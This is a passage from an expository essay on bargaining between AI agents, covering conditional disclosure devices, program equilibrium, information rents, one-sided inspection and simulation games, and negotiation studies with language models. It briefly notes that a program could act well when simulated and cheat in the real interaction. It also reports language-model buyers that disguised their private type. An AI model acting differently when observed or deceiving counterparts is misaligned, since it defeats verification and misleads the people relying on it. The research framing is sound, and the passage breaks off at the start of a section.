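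If country 2 could prove its strength and nothing else, it would not need the condition. But even an agent that can choose exactly which facts to prove may stay silent. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village has warriors camped on a mountain, and warriors who camp higher are stronger. An attacker wants to land close to the camp, while the village wants it to land far from the houses at the foot of the mountain. If the village says nothing, the attacker lands at a height of about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a village with a lower camp is better off staying silent. By the example's formulas, such villages make up about 62 percent of the possible cases. All of them end up fighting, although in some cases both sides would have been better off with a settlement.

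### Devices that choose actions and disclosures

DiGiovanni and Clifton model conditional disclosure as a commitment game, which proceeds in four steps.

1. Each agent learns its own type. All agents share the same beliefs about how likely the various types are.
2. Each agent submits a device, which consists of a rule for disclosing its type and a rule for acting.
3. The disclosure rules look at the other agents' devices and determine who learns whose type. An agent can show its type or withhold it, but cannot show a false one.
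4. The action rules look at the devices, the disclosed types and a public random signal, and choose the actions. The signal lets the agents carry out a joint lottery.

For instance, a device might follow the rule "disclose to B and offer the agreed share if B submitted the agreed device, and otherwise disclose nothing and refuse". Such rules cannot become circular, because they depend on which devices the others submitted, not on what those devices decide.

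DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem says that the equilibrium payoffs of this game are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. "Interim" refers to the stage at which an agent knows its own type but not the others'. Let *t* be the agent's type, *s* the others' types, *a* an action the agent might take, and τ a punishment that the others carry out together. A payoff *x* is interim individually rational for the agent if there is some τ such that, for every type *t*,

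*x*(*t*) ≥ max over *a* of E[*u*(*t*, *s*, *a*, τ(*s*))].

The right side is the most the agent can expect while the others punish it. The punishment τ(*s*) may depend on the punishers' own types, but the same τ must work against every type of the punished agent, because the punishers may not know which type they face.

In the running example, each agent can easily punish the other. A punishes B by offering nothing, which leads to a fight and leaves B with 40, 25 or 10, depending on its type. A can do this without knowing B's type. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, call such punishments uniform and observe that they exist in many auctions and markets with few sellers. B punishes A by refusing every offer, which leaves A with 30.

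To prove that any such payoff is an equilibrium payoff, DiGiovanni and Clifton give every agent a device that checks the others' devices against an agreed list. If all match, the agents disclose their types to one another and carry out the agreement. If exactly one agent has submitted something else, the rest disclose their types to one another but not to the deviator, and together they punish it. The deviator must choose its action knowing only the prior probabilities of the others' types, so it can expect no more than the right side of the inequality and would have done at least as well by keeping to the agreement.

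Conversely, no equilibrium gives a type less than it could secure under any punishment, because that type would otherwise switch to a device that ignores everyone else and takes its best action.

### Why a deviator learns nothing

Punishment can fail if the deviator knows whom it is dealing with. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, study players who write contracts that depend on the text of one another's contracts. They also obtain a folk theorem when everyone knows the payoffs. With private information, the players can reach fewer outcomes than a central designer could, and an example in the working paper by Peters and Szentes (2009) shows why.

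One player knows which of two equally likely situations they are in, and the other does not. The table gives the uninformed player's payoffs.

| Situation | Informed player's action | Payoff from *b*₁ | Payoff from *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*₁ | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | *a*₂ | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | *a*₁ | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | *a*₂ | 4 | 3 |

The players want to agree on *a*₁ and *b*₁ in situation 1 and on *a*₂ and *b*₂ in situation 2, which would give each of them 3 every time. If the uninformed player breaks the agreement without knowing the situation, the informed player can respond with *a*₂ in situation 1 and *a*₁ in situation 2. Whatever the deviator does, it then gets 4 half the time and −1 half the time, an average of 1.5. But if the deviator knows the situation, it can choose its best reply, and no punishment can push its payoff below 19/6, or about 3.17, which is more than the 3 it would get by keeping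 the agreement.

In Peters and Szentes's model, a deviator knows the informed player's type. The uninformed player's action can depend on the type only if the informed player writes a different contract for each type, and a deviator can react to that difference as well as an honest partner can. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as unconditional disclosure. Their own devices avoid it by withholding the type from anyone who has not submitted the agreed device.

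Players do not always need to keep their types secret from a deviator. Peters and Szentes prove that contracts can achieve everything a central designer can if the types are independent and each player's type affects only its own payoff. In that case, nothing a deviator learns about the others' types helps it against the punishment. The running example meets the condition on payoffs, since A's payoff from a fight is 30 whatever B's type is. It would not meet the condition if B's type included a weak point that A could attack.

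### Agreements that would otherwise invite lying

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) shows that when agents can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their types, the equilibrium payoffs are those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible. An agent in this model could always submit the commitment device meant for a different type, so an agreement survives only if no type wants to do that. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on this theorem and drop the incentive compatibility requirement, because agents cannot lie about their types when devices respond to verified types.

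An auction in which both bidders pay their bids, whoever wins, illustrates how much conditional disclosure can be worth. Two firms each have a private value for a good, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Even when they can prove their values, there is an equilibrium in which neither does and each bids half the square of its value. A firm with a value of 0.8 then bids 0.32, and a rival with a value of 0.6 bids 0.18. The first firm wins and gains 0.48, while the rival loses 0.18, so together they keep 0.30 of the 0.8 that the good is worth to the winner.

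With conditional disclosure, the firms' devices could compare the two values and have the firm with the higher value bid a token amount while the other bids nothing. Before learning its rival's value, a firm with a value of 0.8 would expect a payoff of nearly 0.64 from this arrangement instead of 0.32. Without proof of the values, the arrangement would fail because a firm with the lower value would claim to have the higher one.

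### Conditional disclosure in the running example

Suppose A and B can make binding commitments but B cannot prove its type. A settlement that always avoids conflict must give every type of B the same expected amount, since otherwise the types that got less would imitate the type that got most. The tough type will not take less than 40, so every type of B gets at least 40 and A gets at most 60. The 60–40 split is an equilibrium by Forges's theorem, so peace is possible even without verification. But A expects 66 if it offers 25 and risks a fight, so it prefers to do that.

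If B can prove its type, the split can depend on it. The devices could give 40 to a tough B and 25 to either of the other two types. A would then get 60 with probability 0.2 and 75 with probability 0.8, an average of 72, and the agents would never fight. Each type of B gets the same as it did under opaque bargaining, and A gains the 6 that was previously lost to fights. A soft B would gain by passing for a tough one, but A's device gives 40 only to a B that has proved it is tough.

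If a tough B had simply volunteered its proof, the payoffs would have been the same, as in the earlier table, but only because of a tie. Suppose the inspection also showed A a weak point that raised its chance of winning a fight from 50 to 55 percent. A tough B's expected payoff from a fight would fall from 40 to 35, A would offer 35, and B would do better to refuse the inspection. Under conditional disclosure, by the time A learns B's type, it has already committed to giving a tough B 40 and not exploiting the weak point, so the discovery does not lower the offer.

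The theorem shows that this equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will play it. A peaceful division is an equilibrium whenever it gives A at least 30 on average and B's three types at least 40, 25 and 10 respectively. A could get as much as 78, with a soft B getting only 10, or as little as 30. A might have to accept less than the 66 it gets from opaque bargaining, because B's device can commit B to fighting if A submits anything but the agreed device.

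The outcome of opaque bargaining, in which one encounter in five ends in a fight, also meets the theorem's conditions and is therefore another equilibrium. Agents with perfect devices could remain stuck in it, so the theorem does not justify Clifton's inference that agents that do not disclose conditionally must be unable to. Clifton lists the possibility of getting stuck separately and considers it unlikely. That may be true of agents that can discuss the matter beforehand, but they would then have to agree on which of the better equilibria to adopt, and A and B rank them in opposite orders.

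### A program that implements the scheme

Like the exact-copy program, the devices in the proof cooperate only with an exact match. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program, εGroundedFairSIRBot, that responds to its counterpart's behavior (SIR stands for strategic information revelation). It extends Oesterheld's simulation-based program, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its counterpart's simulated move. In the extended version, cooperating means disclosing one's type and playing one's part in the agreement.

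With two players, the program has two parts.

- **Disclosure.** With probability ε, the program discloses its type outright. Otherwise it simulates its counterpart and normally discloses only if the counterpart would disclose and play its own part.
- **Action.** The program checks whether the counterpart discloses, and punishes it if not. If the counterpart does disclose, the program usually simulates the counterpart's action as well, and plays its part only if the counterpart would do the same. Occasionally it skips this second check.

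To stop the chain of simulations, the programs read a shared random number at every level and make the outright moves if it is below ε. Because the number is shared, two copies of the program make these moves together. Moving together matters because a program cannot play its part in an agreement that depends on both types unless the other program has disclosed its type.

The programs cannot detect how deep they are in the chain of simulations. Otherwise, a program could behave well when simulated and cheat in the real interaction.

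The whole chain ends once two consecutive levels draw numbers below ε. Cooperation then passes back up to the real players, as in Oesterheld's program, so two copies of the program carry out the agreement with certainty.

A cheat can exploit the outright moves, though not by much. If *M* is the highest payoff that any player can get in the game, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a deviator gains at most

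δ = *M* × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1).

In the running example *M* is 100, which A would get if B agreed to take nothing. The bound is about 23 when ε is 0.1, enough to tempt either side, and about 2 when ε is 0.01. But a smaller ε makes the chain longer. Getting two consecutive draws below ε takes about 110 levels on average when ε is 0.1 and about 10,100 when it is 0.01. The number of program calls grows exponentially with the depth, so a practical version would have to store and reuse results.

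The bound also covers only the deviator's gain, and its victim may lose more. The program sometimes discloses its type to a counterpart that it then punishes, and in the country example a sneak attack could harm country 2 far more than it benefits country 1. An agent with a dangerous weak point would therefore want ε to be very small.

The program also makes the opposite mistake of occasionally punishing a counterpart that would have cooperated. When the next level is due to make its outright moves, the program runs its counterpart's disclosure code only until that code calls another program. This truncation causes the mistake, but it guarantees that the simulations end.

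### What the agents would have to build

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal standard, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment ability it requires. Before the program runs, a counterpart has to read the source code to check the disclosure rule, and that code may contain the agent's type. Even if B wrote a flawless rule for withholding its cost of fighting, A could read the cost in the same file. An agent might avoid this by keeping its strategy and its private information in separate modules and showing only the strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that releases only what the devices agree to disclose. In either case, the agent still has to prove that the code it showed governs its behaviour.

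Agents from different developers may also be unable to understand each other's devices. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters rather than written in code, and an agent that cannot verify a commitment has no reason to disclose anything in return. Relying on a language model's approximate reading, as in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, would be risky. If B wrongly concludes that A has committed to the agreement, B reveals its type to an agent that is free to exploit that information, and cannot take the disclosure back.

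How to build the program with machine learning is an open question. DiGiovanni and Clifton think learned strategies could replace the parts of the code that choose actions. They cite a 2021 study in which Adrian Hutter did this with simpler programs of the same family.

Even programs that judge each other by behaviour must be written for the same agreement. Suppose A's program is written to pay B 40 if B is tough, 25 if medium and 25 if soft, while B's program expects 40, 35 and 35. They settle if B is tough. If B is medium or soft, each program finds that the other will not carry out the agreement it was written for, and they fight, although A and B would have settled peacefully in both cases under opaque bargaining.

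## What an agent loses when its reservation value is revealed

Conditional disclosure protects B because A commits to a division before it learns B's type. If A makes no commitment, it reads B's cost of fighting, works out the least B would accept, and offers exactly that.

| B's type | Probability | B's payoff, opaque | B's payoff, A reads the type | A's payoff, opaque | A's payoff, A reads the type |
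|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tough | 0.2 | 40 (fight) | 40 | 30 (fight) | 60 |
| medium | 0.4 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| soft | 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 75 | 90 |
| average | | 28 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

The agents never fight, so their combined payoff rises from 94 to 100. A gains 12, of which 6 was previously lost to fights. The other 6 is what B loses on average, since it loses the soft type's information rent of 15 with probability 0.4.

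The tough type gains nothing from the peace, because A keeps the whole 30 that the fight would have destroyed.

### When there is no conflict to remove

B can also lose its rents when inspection prevents no fights. Suppose B is tough with probability 0.5, and medium or soft with probability 0.25 each. If A cannot read B's type, offering 40 gives A 60 for certain. Offering 25 would give A 75 half the time and 30 otherwise, an average of 52.5, and offering 10 would give A an average of 45. So A offers 40, every type accepts, and there is no fight even without inspection.

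If A can read B's type, it still offers a tough B 40, but it offers a medium B 25 and a soft B 10. A's average payoff rises from 60 to 71.25, and B's falls from 40 to 28.75. Inspection transfers 11.25 from B to A and leaves the total at 100.

If the other two types stay equally likely, A switches from offering 25 to offering 40 when the chance of a tough B reaches one third. Compared with offering 40, offering 25 still gains A 15 if B accepts and loses it 30 if B fights, so it is worthwhile only below that threshold. B's average rent rises from 5 just below the threshold to 15 just above it, because A now offers every type 40. B therefore has the most to lose from inspection just above one third, where inspection no longer prevents any fights because every type already accepts A's offer.

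*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's agent whose user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The agent needs to know the upper limit so it can tell when to walk away, but a seller that learns the limit knows how far it can raise its price.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both uniform on [0, 1], as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, but the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller with cost *c* that asks *p* earns *p* − *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so its best price is (1 + *c*)/2. A seller with cost 0.2 therefore asks 0.6 and misses every deal with a buyer whose value is between 0.2 and 0.6.

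At the best price, the seller expects a gain of (1 − *c*)²/4 and the buyer expects (1 − *c*)²/8. The average of (1 − *c*)² over all costs is 1/3, which gives the seller 1/12 and the buyer 1/24. If the seller can read the buyer's value, it charges exactly that value whenever this exceeds its cost. Every worthwhile trade then happens, the seller expects 1/6, and the buyer expects 0. Half of the seller's extra 1/12 comes from deals that its price used to prevent, and the other half is the 1/24 that the buyer loses.

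### How the agents divide what they save

In all of these cases, the side that reads the other's type also makes a final offer. If B made the offer instead, A would get 30 whether or not it could read B's type, and B would lose nothing by revealing it. B's loss therefore depends as much on the rule for dividing the gains as on what A learns.

Suppose that, once A knows B's type, the agents avoid a fight and split equally the value it would have destroyed. A fight with a tough B destroys 30, so each side gets its payoff from fighting plus 15, which is 55 for B and 45 for A. A medium B gets 47.5 and a soft one gets 40. A now expects only 54, compared with 66 under opaque bargaining. A would rather not know B's type and keep making take-it-or-leave-it offers, even though one in five leads to a fight.

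Some divisions between these extremes would suit both sides. The savings average 48, so A expects 30 plus its share of 48, and needs 75 percent of the savings to match its opaque payoff of 66. B expects 22 plus its own share, and needs 12.5 percent to match its opaque payoff of 28. Any rule that gives A between 75 and 87.5 percent of the savings therefore leaves neither side worse off on average. An equal split, which many people would call fair, is well outside that range because A was in a strong position to begin with.

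### What "without transferring power" could mean

An inspection that raises the total can pass or fail as "neutral" depending on what one compares. There are at least three standards.

- **No type worse off.** A, and each type of B, expects at least what it expected under opaque bargaining.
- **No side worse off.** A and B each expect at least as much as before when B's payoff is averaged over its types.
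- **Unchanged shares.** Each side keeps the same share of the gains, meaning what the agents get on average beyond their payoffs from fighting.

Under opaque bargaining, A gets 36 more than the 30 it would get from a fight, and B gets 6 more than its average of 22. A's share of the gains is therefore 36 out of 42, or about 86 percent.

| Arrangement | B's payoff if tough / medium / soft | A's average | B's average | A's share of the gains | No type worse off | No side worse off | Unchanged shares |
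|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bargaining | 40 / 25 / 25 | 66 | 28 | 86% | – | – | – |
| A reads B's type and makes the offer | 40 / 25 / 10 | 78 | 22 | 100% | no | no | no |
| Equal split of the savings | 55 / 47.5 / 40 | 54 | 46 | 50% | no | no | no |
| B gets a quarter of the savings | 47.5 / 36.25 / 25 | 66 | 34 | 75% | yes | yes | no |
| B gets a seventh of the savings | 44.3 / 31.4 / 18.6 | 71.1 | 28.9 | 86% | no | yes | yes |
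| Conditional disclosure, as in the previous section | 40 / 25 / 25 | 72 | 28 | 87.5% | yes | yes | no |

If inspection leaves no type worse off, neither side is worse off on average. The same is true if the sides' shares stay the same and inspection does not shrink the total, but some types can still lose. When B gets a seventh of the savings, for example, both sides gain on average and their shares stay the same, yet a soft B gets 18.6 instead of 25.

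The conditional agreement would meet all three standards if it paid every type of B an extra 0.86. A would then expect 71.1 and B would expect 28.9, and A's share would return to 86 percent.

The other two cases fail every standard. When B is tough half the time and A simply makes the offer, A's share rises from 73 to 100 percent, B loses on average, and two of B's types are worse off. The agents were not fighting anyway, so there are no savings to compensate anyone. A can avoid making any type worse off only if it keeps offering 40 to all of them, which means ignoring what it has read. In the named-price case, the buyer's share of the gains falls from a third to nothing.

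The standard that matters depends on who has to agree and when. A developer that does not yet know what type its system will be cares about the average. An agent that already knows it is soft cares about the soft type's payoff and will not be persuaded by B's average gain. Unchanged shares are closest to the literal meaning of bargaining power, but no agent needs them to consent. Under the conditional agreement, A's share rises by less than two percentage points and nobody loses anything, so it would be odd to reject the agreement because of that rise.

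### Whether information rents deserve protection

One could object that the soft type has no claim to its 15, since it gets this money only because A is ignorant. These rents also cause the fighting, because A risks a fight only to avoid paying more of them. If inspection reveals B's type, B loses the rents, but A no longer has a reason to risk a fight.

B may not deserve this rent, but when A reads B's type, the rent goes to A, which did nothing to earn it either. When B is tough half the time, this transfer prevents no fights.

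The more practical reply is that inspection requires B's cooperation, and B will refuse if it expects to lose by it. How strong this reply is depends on when B decides. If B already knows its type, refusing may not protect a soft B's rent, because unraveling can lead A to offer 10 to any B that refuses. A developer that decides before it knows its system's type is in a stronger position. It expects to lose 6 from inspection, and it can avoid this by building a system that nobody can read, since that choice reveals nothing about the type.

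A gains 12 from the inspection and B loses 6, so A could try to buy B's consent. If they agree on a fee between 6 and 12 before B knows its type, both are better off on average. Buying consent is harder once B knows its type. A soft B that could otherwise expect 25 will want at least 15, and if A pays 15 to every B that submits to inspection, it ends up with 63, less than the 66 it started with. A can afford the fee only if it reads B's type first and pays only soft types. Its total payments are then 40, 25 and 25, depending on B's type, the same as under the conditional agreement. A therefore has a selfish reason to respect B's rent, since doing so costs it 6 on average and gets it an inspection worth 12.

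Inspection that holds every agent to its reservation value also rewards agents for becoming better able to fight. If A can't read B's cost of fighting, a soft B that spends money to cut that cost from 40 to 25 gets the same offer as before, as long as A's beliefs stay the same. If A can read the cost, its offer rises from 10 to 25.

### Experiments with people

The calculations assume that A takes everything it can. Economists have found in a series of experiments that people often behave differently when they learn what a deal is worth to someone else. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, review one they ran in 1979. Pairs of anonymous players at separate computer terminals exchanged typed messages to agree on how to divide lottery tickets. A player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning their own cash prize, and both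 players got nothing if they failed to agree.

In one of the games, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and they divided the tickets almost evenly, with the player with the larger prize getting an average of 2.5 percentage points more. In the 11 pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got an average of 34.6 points more, or roughly 67 percent of the tickets to 33. Equal expected winnings would have required a 75 to 25 split. When both prizes were $1, what the players knew made almost no difference.

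John Nash's theory of bargaining, a common benchmark in economics, predicts an even division of the tickets in every case. Under the theory, knowing the prizes should not matter, because the prizes affect neither what the players can agree on nor what happens if they don't agree. Yet the player with the larger prize lost about a third of its tickets when the other player knew about that prize.

This loss differs somewhat from a soft B's, because both players knew that each would get zero without a deal. The information instead revealed how much each stood to gain from one. The result still suggests that a party can lose by revealing how much it wants an agreement, even when its reservation value was never secret.

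The effect seems to depend on what people regard as a reasonable claim. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a follow-up in which the prizes were chips with a cash value. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what the chips were worth, still divided the tickets about evenly. They could have argued for equal chips just as others had argued for equal money, but that argument evidently had no effect.

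In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had two players bargain over lottery tickets, one for a $20 prize and the other for a $5 prize. To test whose knowledge mattered, they varied which players knew both prizes and whether each knew what the other had been told. According to Roth's (1986) summary in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, agreements clustered around an even division of the tickets. When the $5 player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared at 20 percent for the $20 player and 80 percent for the $5 player, which gives each an expected $4. The $20 player's knowledge of both prizes did not produce this second cluster.

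Knowing both prizes did not always help the $5 players. Disagreement was most common, at 33 percent, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and the $5 player could not tell whether the $20 player knew. A $20 player who honestly doubted that the other prize was only $5 then looked just like one who was pretending to doubt it. Among pairs who were unsure what the other side knew, the extra disagreements cancelled out the $5 players' better terms, so they did no better on average than when they knew only their own prize, and the $20 players did worse. A verified inspection would remove this doubt, since neither side would have to take the other's word.

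Roth and Schoumaker concluded that information affects the division by changing what bargainers expect of each other. In their hypothetical example, someone has bargained many times and always received 80 percent, because every opponent was secretly working for the experimenter. If a new opponent knows this record and each side must write down a final demand, it is risky for the opponent to ask for more than 20 percent. Their experiment confirmed that different expectations can sustain themselves and lead to different payoffs in the same game. Inspecting an agent's private facts may therefore not settle the division, though a history of past deals may.

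### When disclosure strengthens the side it exposes

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, argue that an employer benefits when its past wage deals become public, even though workers then learn how much it is willing to pay. In their model, a firm that gives one worker a high wage can expect the others to hear of it and renegotiate. A raise for one worker therefore costs the firm far more than that worker's wage, which makes its refusal credible. As a result, workers lose individual bargaining power and average wages fall.

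Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson estimate that US state laws protecting workers' right to ask about their coworkers' pay lowered wages by about 2 percent overall. The effect was weaker where workers had little individual bargaining power, such as under a collective agreement, which is what we would expect if the laws work by making employers tougher in individual negotiations. Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen (2019), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market*, found larger effects in online markets for temporary, low-skill jobs. Under transparency, wages there were more equal but lower, and employers hired more. In a field experiment, employers' profits rose by 27 percent.

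Transparency helps the employer but would hurt a soft B, because B reveals the least it would accept, while the employer reveals the deals it makes. Making its deals visible commits the employer, much as showing a counterpart a rule to refuse anything under 40 would. An AI agent that bargains with thousands of counterparts who can all see its other deals would be in the employer's position. Its counterparts might welcome the openness at first but end up with worse terms.

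### Information rents among language models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measures part of what private information is worth to language models when they bargain. It reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller usually knows only that the two are equally likely. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

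The best possible deal creates a profit of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand therefore wants the seller to believe that demand is low. In the main negotiations, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, high-demand buyers kept 55.8 percent of the profit and low-demand buyers kept 51.1 percent. Those shares were 12.7 and 4 percentage points above what equilibrium theory predicts.

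It is less clear that the models got this by hiding their type. Liang and Xu had another language model classify the buyers' messages and private reasoning. By its classification, high-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones in 13.8 percent of their turns, while low-demand buyers tried the reverse in 1.3 percent. High-demand buyers also ordered too little in 39.1 percent of deals, which is consistent with hiding their type. But the weakest models ordered the least and disguised themselves least often, so much of the under-ordering was probably miscalculation. High-demand buyers also truthfully revealed their type, outright or by implication, in 48.2 percent of turns, so they would probably lose little more from an inspection.

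One arm of the study comes close to measuring the rent. Liang and Xu changed what the seller believed about the chance of high demand while keeping the actual mix of buyers even. The buyers in this arm were impatient and the sellers patient. On average, buyers kept 44.2 percent of the profit when the seller put the chance at 0.3, 40.2 percent at 0.5, and 37.1 percent at 0.7. Only the seller's belief differed, and it lowered the buyers' share by 7 points. The share fell most for buyers based on Google's models, from 31.1 to 19.2 percent, while buyers based on Alibaba's Qwen models kept around 70 percent whatever the seller believed.

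Liang and Xu never let the seller see the buyer's type, so the full loss from disclosure could be larger than they found. When Erdogan and colleagues revealed exact values, some models reached agreement more often but divided the gains less equally. In short negotiations, the side that made the first offer tended to keep most of the gains.

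## When one side is easier to inspect than the other

Two agents that open themselves to each other on equal terms may still learn very different amounts. Duclaux and colleagues allow for this by giving each player its own transparency map, so one program can receive its counterpart's full text while the counterpart gets only a vague description. This gap can arise because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, while others keep them secret. Anyone can download a published model and negotiate with private copies as often as they like, noting which offers it accepts. If the weights are secret, people can query the model only through its developer's service, where the developer can limit the questions.

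How easily an agent can be inspected also depends on its design. A counterpart can quickly understand a one-line rule such as "accept 25 or more", but nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do.

Even with the same access, a more skilled agent learns more. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter seller agent, which bargains with several buyers at once, became better at working out what buyers were willing to pay after training that rewarded profit. It captured at least as much of the gains as general-purpose models with more than a trillion parameters. It did this through bargaining alone, without seeing anyone's code.

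The gap in transparency may be widest between AI systems and people. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way humans cannot. A person negotiating with an AI agent might be able to study its code or practice against a copy of it, but the agent cannot copy the person.

### Being readable can help or hurt

Whether the side that is easier to inspect loses depends on what the other side reads. If A reads B's type, a soft B loses its rent of 15. But if, before A makes its offer, B irrevocably binds itself to refuse anything below 69, and A can read this rule, then A offers 69. A keeps 31 that way, while a lower offer would lead to a fight, from which A gets 30.

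| What A can read | B's payoff if tough / medium / soft | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40 / 25 / 25 | 66 | 28 |
| B's type | 40 / 25 / 10 | 78 | 22 |
| B's rule to refuse anything below 69 | 69 / 69 / 69 | 31 | 69 |

Every type of B gains from the rule. Even if A also knew that B was soft, it could not exploit this, because the rule prevents B from accepting less. A would be better off if it could not read the rule. It would then offer 25 whether or not B had bound itself. Binding itself would lead B into a fight, so B would have no reason to do it.

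B has this advantage only if it commits first and A cannot commit to ignoring B's rule. If both sides commit at once, their demands may clash. If A had already bound itself to offer 25 whatever B's code contained, and B knew this, a soft B that adopted the rule would get 10 from a fight instead of 25 from a deal, and the other two types would gain nothing from the rule. The rule must also be irrevocable, since a medium or soft B that could drop it at the last moment would accept 25, and A would know that. B also has to know A's payoff from fighting quite accurately, because the demand for 69 would start a fight if fighting were worth 32 to A instead of 30.

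### When one agent can simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies one-sided inspection in general. In its simulation games, one player can give up some payoff to run the other's program and see exactly what it will do. The simulated program either cannot detect the simulation or cannot react to it. The simulator then takes whatever action is best for itself given what it saw, so, like A, it cannot commit to ignoring what it learns.

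Their main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Bobble takes all $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would probably defect, so Alice declines and neither gains anything.

Now let Alice pay $7,000 to simulate the AI before deciding. She cannot simply do this every time and rely on Bobble to cooperate. If Bobble always cooperated, she would save the money and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then do better to defect. But there is an equilibrium in which both players randomise:

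- Bobble defects 7 percent of the time. A simulation saves Alice $100,000 when it reveals a defection, so on average it is worth exactly the $7,000 it costs.
- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating, or $150,000 one time in six by defecting, which comes to the same average.

Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The old outcome, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out, is still an equilibrium.

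If simulating became cheaper, Alice would still do it five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent and Bobble's payoffs do not depend on her costs. Bobble, however, would defect less often. At a cost of $1,000, it would defect 1 percent of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750.

Kovařík and colleagues extend this to what they call generalised trust games, in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could first visibly commit to one action. With some technical exceptions for ties, simulation then creates an equilibrium that is better for both, as long as it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The running example is not a generalised trust game, because B would visibly commit to demanding 69, leaving A with 31 instead of 66.

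A simulator that is paid to simulate always does so. The simulated player then becomes the leader, because it chooses its action knowing that the simulator will see it and respond. Kovařík and colleagues use a small game to show that this can hurt the simulator. The simulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Simulated player chooses left | Simulated player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
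| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the simulated player does better by choosing left, whatever the simulator does, so the simulator chooses down and gets 2. If the simulator always sees the simulated player's choice before moving, the simulated player switches to right, because the simulator's best response to right is up. The simulator then gets 1 and the simulated player gets 2. This second outcome is an equilibrium even if simulation is optional and free.

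In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a player who tries to guess a number the other has picked, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. With ten numbers to choose from, the guesser loses 0.8 on average. If it can simulate the other player for free, it wins every time.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example, two partners could each make 100 from a joint project. One would then protect its share with a random four-letter password. The other would not risk a guess, since a wrong one means jail. But if it could easily simulate its partner, it would learn the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to join, so the project never happens.

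### When the simulated agent can randomise

The 2023 model assumes that a simulation reveals the exact action, even if the program chooses at random. A real agent might use randomness that nobody can predict, so the simulator would learn only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) finds that the benefit of simulation in the simple trust game then disappears.

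In their version, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot acts for him. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn its probability of cooperating. She gains on average by lending if that probability is above 83.3 percent. Bob can therefore replace a fully cooperative robot with one that cooperates 83.5 percent of the time, and Alice, having already paid for the simulation, will still lend. But her average gain from lending is now only about $200, less than the $2,000 she paid to simulate. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and in the only equilibrium she does not lend.

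Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can lend in a safer way, which earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates more than about 88.2 percent of the time. Bob makes much more when she trusts him fully, so he has reason to stay above that level. If his robot cooperates 88.3 percent of the time, Alice gains about $6,000 from full trust, which is more than the simulation costs. In equilibrium, Bob mostly uses this robot and occasionally uses one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise lends the safer way, and both make a profit.

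In the running example, B likewise leaves A with 31 because A could get 30 by fighting. If fighting would get A 50 instead, B could demand no more than 49. So a side that reads its counterpart's commitments is protected mainly by what it can get without an agreement.

Kovařík and colleagues found that unpredictable randomness also has benefits. A simulation cannot reveal a password the partner has yet to generate at random, so some projects that exact prediction would ruin can go ahead. They also proved that deciding whether this kind of simulation can improve a game is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large game.

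### Language models that know the other side's limit

In the theory, the side that reads the other's type uses it to take more of the gains. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested whether language models do this and found the opposite. They told some agents the other side's limit price and gave others only a range, so their experiment measures how agents use this information once they have it.

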